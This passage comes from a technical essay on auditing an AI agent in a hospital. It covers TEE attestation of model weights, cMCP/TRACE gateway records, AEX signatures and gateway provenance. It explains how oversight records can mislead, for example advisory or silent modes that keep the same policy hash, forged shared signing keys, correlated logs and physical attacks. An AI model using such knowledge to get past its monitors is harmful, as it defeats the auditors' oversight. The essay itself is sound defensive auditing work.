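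The digest is evidence only if the machine that runs the model measures the weights and signs the result. An Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes something closer to this, in which the developer signs the weights, a signing key belongs to one running copy of the model, and each output carries a signature. The hospital holds the weights, so it can have measured software hash them as they load, without the developer's help.

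TRACE's reference implementation, described in AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), is a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules. The project's summary of the most-used fields in its records lists no field for the model. That omission is reasonable for a program that sits between the agent and its tools, but the hospital would need separate evidence about the model.

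### How the policy fields could mislead

Before handling any calls, cMCP hashes its own code, its rules and its configuration. On AMD and Intel chips, it puts the result in the part of the hardware report reserved for the virtual machine's own data. The chip signs whatever the software puts there, so an administrator could start a different program that supplies the approved hash. To rule this out, the auditor has to confirm from the chip's own measurement that the approved gateway did the hashing.

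The enforcement mode determines what cMCP does with a forbidden call. In enforcing mode, the default, it blocks the call. In advisory mode it logs the violation and lets the call through, and in silent mode it neither blocks nor logs. The rule files and their policy hash are the same in all three modes, so an auditor who checked only the hash could accept a gateway that had blocked nothing.

Two other settings affect how much a record proves. By default, cMCP treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours, whereas Spina and colleagues recommend checking a running system every 60 seconds. In those 24 hours, an agent making 20 calls a second could make about 1.7 million calls. cMCP also has a software mode for ordinary computers, which signs records without hardware proof. The auditor should not rely on such a record to guard against a dishonest administrator, even if its signature is valid.

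### Three calls to a confidential database

For each tool call, cMCP's transcript gives the tool's name, the data class and the decision. This protects privacy, but it omits which patients' records the agent read, which is what the hospital's auditor most needs to know. If the agent read the record of patient 3041 on Ward 3 and then that of patient 5107 on Ward 5, the two entries could be identical: patient database, confidential, allowed. AgenTrust's claim that each field in a TRACE record is "independently verifiable" is therefore too strong. An outsider can check which data class the record gives, but not whether that class is correct for the data.

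The number of calls is more useful. If the transcript contains three calls but the database recorded five reads under the agent's account, the auditor can ask about the difference.

Siddique states that the signed record covers only the gateway. It lists the tools the agent called through the gateway, the policy decision on each call, and the rules the gateway had loaded. Siddique leaves attesting the tool server to later work. For now, a database could return the wrong patient's record without changing anything in the transcript. The gateway signs one record per session by default, but an operator can configure it to sign one per call. The hospital would want one per call, because a session might include several patients.

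### The verdict, the log entry and the missing links

"Affirming" is a verifier's conclusion, so its value depends on who runs the verifier. According to an IETF draft, relying parties have to understand a verifier's results and trust the verifier. The hospital should therefore not run the verifier itself. The sample contains the measurement and a link to an AMD web service, but not the report that the chip signed. The hospital should keep that report so that the auditor can repeat the check.

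The log entry helps show that nobody changed the record after logging it, but not that the record's contents are true or even consistent. In the sample, the time of issue, given as a count of seconds, corresponds to 23 June 2025, while the log entry's name contains the date 23 June 2026. This is probably a mistake in an illustration. But a real record with the same contradiction could carry a valid signature and a genuine log entry, so the auditor's program would have to compare the dates itself.

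The sample has no nonce and no hash of the user's request or the model's answer. It gives the type of chip but not its location. A hospital that used exactly these fields could attach the same record to any summary from that session, so it would need a different design to connect the record to one particular summary.

### AEX: tying an answer to its request

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposed such a design in March. AEX adds a signature to an existing AI service without changing the rest of its messages:

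1. The user's program asks for an attestation and can include a nonce.
2. The issuer, meaning the party that signs, hashes the request together with the nonce. The user chooses which parts of the request the hash covers. It can also cover the absence of a field, so that a program in between cannot add that field unnoticed.
3. The issuer hashes the complete answer and signs both hashes together.
4. The user's program recalculates the hashes and checks the signature.

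Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. If *r* is the hash of the original request, *e* the hash of the request after any approved changes, and *C*1, *C*2 and so on the pieces, AEX builds a chain that in simplified form is

*chain*0 = H(*r*, *e*)

*chain*1 = H(*chain*0, H(1, *C*1))

*chain*2 = H(*chain*1, H(2, *C*2)).

The issuer signs the last value. That value changes if anyone removes, alters or moves a piece of evidence, or attaches the same pieces to another request.

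The hospital's harness makes approved changes to the doctor's request, adding instructions and patient data. In AEX, a trusted program that rewrites a request signs a receipt linking the request's old hash to its new one. The auditor can then follow the request from the doctor to the model without treating every addition as tampering.

Guan built a prototype and timed 100 runs across five situations. All 100 passed verification, which took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the situation. This is evidence that the signatures can be checked quickly, but the whole test ran on one computer with a simulated model, so it is not evidence that the system works across companies.

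AEX does not prove which weights produced the answer or rule out hidden instructions. If the issuer is dishonest, the signature shows only that the issuer signed. Guan suggests combining AEX with a TEE, which would first attest the software that serves the model. At the hospital, the signing key should therefore exist only inside the TEE that loaded the weights.

### Evidence about a gateway, but not the model behind it

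Some companies send requests through a gateway that chooses among several AI providers. The gateway's operator also writes the records that justify the bill. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites a study of 428 such services that found malicious code inserted into tool calls and one transfer from a wallet the researchers controlled.

In their design, the customer sends a contract with each request. The contract might allow provider A first, and provider B only if A times out. A program inside a TEE combines the contract with the operator's own policy and uses only the routes that both allow. The program then calls the provider and signs a closing record of every attempt, the provider's reported usage, the expected charge and a hash of the answer. The customer's program checks this record against the contract and the answer it received.

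The order of the attempts is part of the evidence. In one test, someone removed the failed attempt at A from the record and left the successful one at B. The answer had arrived normally, and B was a permitted provider, but the customer's program rejected the record because the contract did not allow B to be tried first.

| | AEX | Gateway-path provenance |
|---|---|---|
| What the signed record connects | The request and the answer | The request, the permitted route, every attempt, the charge and the answer |
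| Is a TEE necessary? | No | Yes |
| Measured cost | Median verification time of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds | 0.44 milliseconds added to the 95th-percentile response time, with one request at a time; peak throughput 78.9% of an ordinary gateway's |
| Conditions of the test | 100 runs with a simulated model | A simulated provider, without a TEE |
| Evidence of the weights | None | None |

Wang and Tian also ran their system in a TEE on Amazon's cloud, where it completed 30 live requests that named the model gpt-5.5. Each contract in that trial allowed only one route. The signed records can show that the gateway contacted the permitted provider and asked for that model, but, as Wang and Tian state, the records do not establish which model the provider ran.

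This limit matters less inside the hospital, where the auditor could also have attestations from the model servers. A gateway record could show that a ward's request went to server 1, and server 1's attestation could show which weights it had loaded. The gateway would need to check server 1's key when connecting to it. However, Wang and Tian do not promise a complete set of records. The operator can withhold a closing record, so the hospital would also have to compare the number of records with the number of summaries.

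### When several fields amount to one piece of evidence

The weights digest, policy hash and transcript in a TRACE record can expose different mistakes by an honest operator, such as loading an old model or the wrong rule file. But one key signs all three, so someone who can forge one can forge the others, and a match on all three does not count as three separate pieces of evidence against forgery.

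In an earlier example, a valid hardware report had a likelihood ratio of 100 and raised the auditor's odds from 9:1 to 900:1. If forgery is the only worry, the ratio for all three fields together is still 100, and the correct odds are still 900:1. An auditor who counted the fields as independent would instead calculate a ratio of 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 and odds of 9 million to 1.

Siddique acknowledges that the design assumes the attacker does not have physical possession of the machine, but the hospital does. A successful attack such as TEE.fail could make the model, the filter and the transcript all look correct.

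Evidence adds more when it has a different weak point. The 250-answer test in the section on identifying models, for example, did not depend on the chip's keys. A pass had a likelihood ratio of about 4.2, so it would have raised the odds from 900:1 to about 3,800:1 if the auditor had run the test in March and the hospital had not recognised the prompts.

The same reasoning applies to access logs. Imagine two logs that each miss 5% of the agent's reads. The chance that both miss a particular read is

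P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first does).

If the logs fail independently, this is 5% × 5% = 0.25%. If one administrator controls both, or one fault affects both, it can be as high as 5%. The table applies the formula to the 15,500 reads the hospital's agent would make in March, at five reads per summary.

| Relationship between the logs | If the first misses a read, chance that the second does too | Chance that both miss it | Expected number missing from both |
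|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0.25% | 39 |
| Some shared causes | 50% | 2.5% | 388 |
| The same reads missing from both | 100% | 5% | 775 |

In the last case, the second log adds nothing. A third log that the same administrator could edit would not help either, but a third independent log would reduce the expected number to about two.

These averages describe accidental gaps. A dishonest administrator would choose which reads to remove, and could remove the same ones from every log they can alter. Giving each log a different administrator makes this harder, because the administrators would have to cooperate. The logs should also use different software and signing keys where possible, since a shared fault or a stolen key could affect both logs even if the administrators are honest.

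### The smallest set that answers the hospital's four questions

Suppose the hospital and the auditor had agreed in February on what to collect. The hospital's servers are offline, so the auditor installs a small computer in the building as a witness and keeps control of it. The smallest set of evidence I would expect a sceptical auditor to accept has five parts, but this depends on the case.

| Evidence | Who produces or keeps it | What it answers |
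|---|---|---|
| Inspections in February and April, with a list of chip identifiers and seals on the server cases | The auditor | Where the computation ran |
| Regular attestations covering the weights, the filter's rules and the access settings | The TEE signs them, and the witness sends the nonces and keeps the replies | Which model ran, and which policies were loaded |
| A signed receipt for each summary, with the request number, hashes of the prompt and summary, and the filter's decision | Software inside the TEE signs it, and the patient-file system keeps it | Which model and filter handled that summary |
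| A database log with the request number, ward and patient number for each read | The database team keeps it and regularly sends checkpoints to the witness | Which data the agent read |
| A record of network connections | A separate network team | Whether the servers stayed off the internet |

The parts support one another only if their details match. The chip identifier in each attestation should be on the auditor's list. The key that signed a receipt should appear in an attestation from the same period, and the request number in the receipt should appear in the database's log.

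At 09:14 one morning in March, a doctor on Ward 3 asks for a discharge summary for patient 3041, and the ward's software numbers the request 8841. The database records a read of patient 3041 under that number. The receipt for request 8841 shows that the filter passed the draft, and the hash in the receipt matches the summary in the patient's file. The key that signed the receipt appears in an attestation that reached the witness that morning, along with the approved weights digest and filter rules. The chip that signed the attestation is in the basement. The auditor can now answer all four questions about the same summary.

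The database shows that at 09:15, under request 8842 from Ward 3, the agent read the record of patient 5107, who is on Ward 5. The approved model handled that request too, and the filter passed the draft, but the agent still broke the ward rule. The auditor can report the breach with the time, the patient and the ward that made the request, and the hospital can look for the fault in its access settings.

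Finally, the auditor compares totals. March's 3,100 summaries should have 3,100 receipts, and each database read under the agent's account should have a request number. A missing receipt or a read without a request number shows where the evidence for March is incomplete, but it does not prove misconduct.

### What the evidence costs

The computing and storage needs are modest at the hospital's volume. Hashing the weights takes a few minutes each time the server starts, and even the largest slowdown Asad and Grunseid measured would hardly matter for 100 summaries a day. If the receipts were about as large as Wang and Tian's closing records, which were mostly under 1.8 kilobytes, March's 3,100 receipts would take up about 5 megabytes.

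Staff time would probably cost more. Every update to the measured software changes its measurement, so someone has to review the update and approve a new reference value. The witness needs maintenance, and the auditor has to visit twice. The hospital may also have to buy servers with suitable chips and adapt its software. In July, Siddique listed support for confidential GPUs among cMCP's future work, so the hospital could not rely on that gateway alone to attest the chips that run its model.

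If the auditor considers a physical attack by the hospital a serious risk despite the seals, the server could be moved to an independent data centre, which would add the cost of rent and a secure connection.

### When less is enough

If the auditor asks only about the ward rule, the hospital can leave out the TEE. It can answer that question at much lower cost with a separate account for each ward's agent, a database log controlled by another team and an outside witness. If the auditor asks only whether the servers are in the basement, an inspection is enough.

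If the only worry is honest mistakes, ordinary logs and weekly checks of the weight files and the filter's settings may also be enough.

Nobody can create this evidence in April for a system that ran without it in March. The auditor could still inspect the basement, examine the database's log and test any unedited drafts the hospital had saved. If the hospital had kept no attestations or receipts, the auditor should record the questions about the model and the policies as unverified for March, and the hospital could start collecting the evidence for May.
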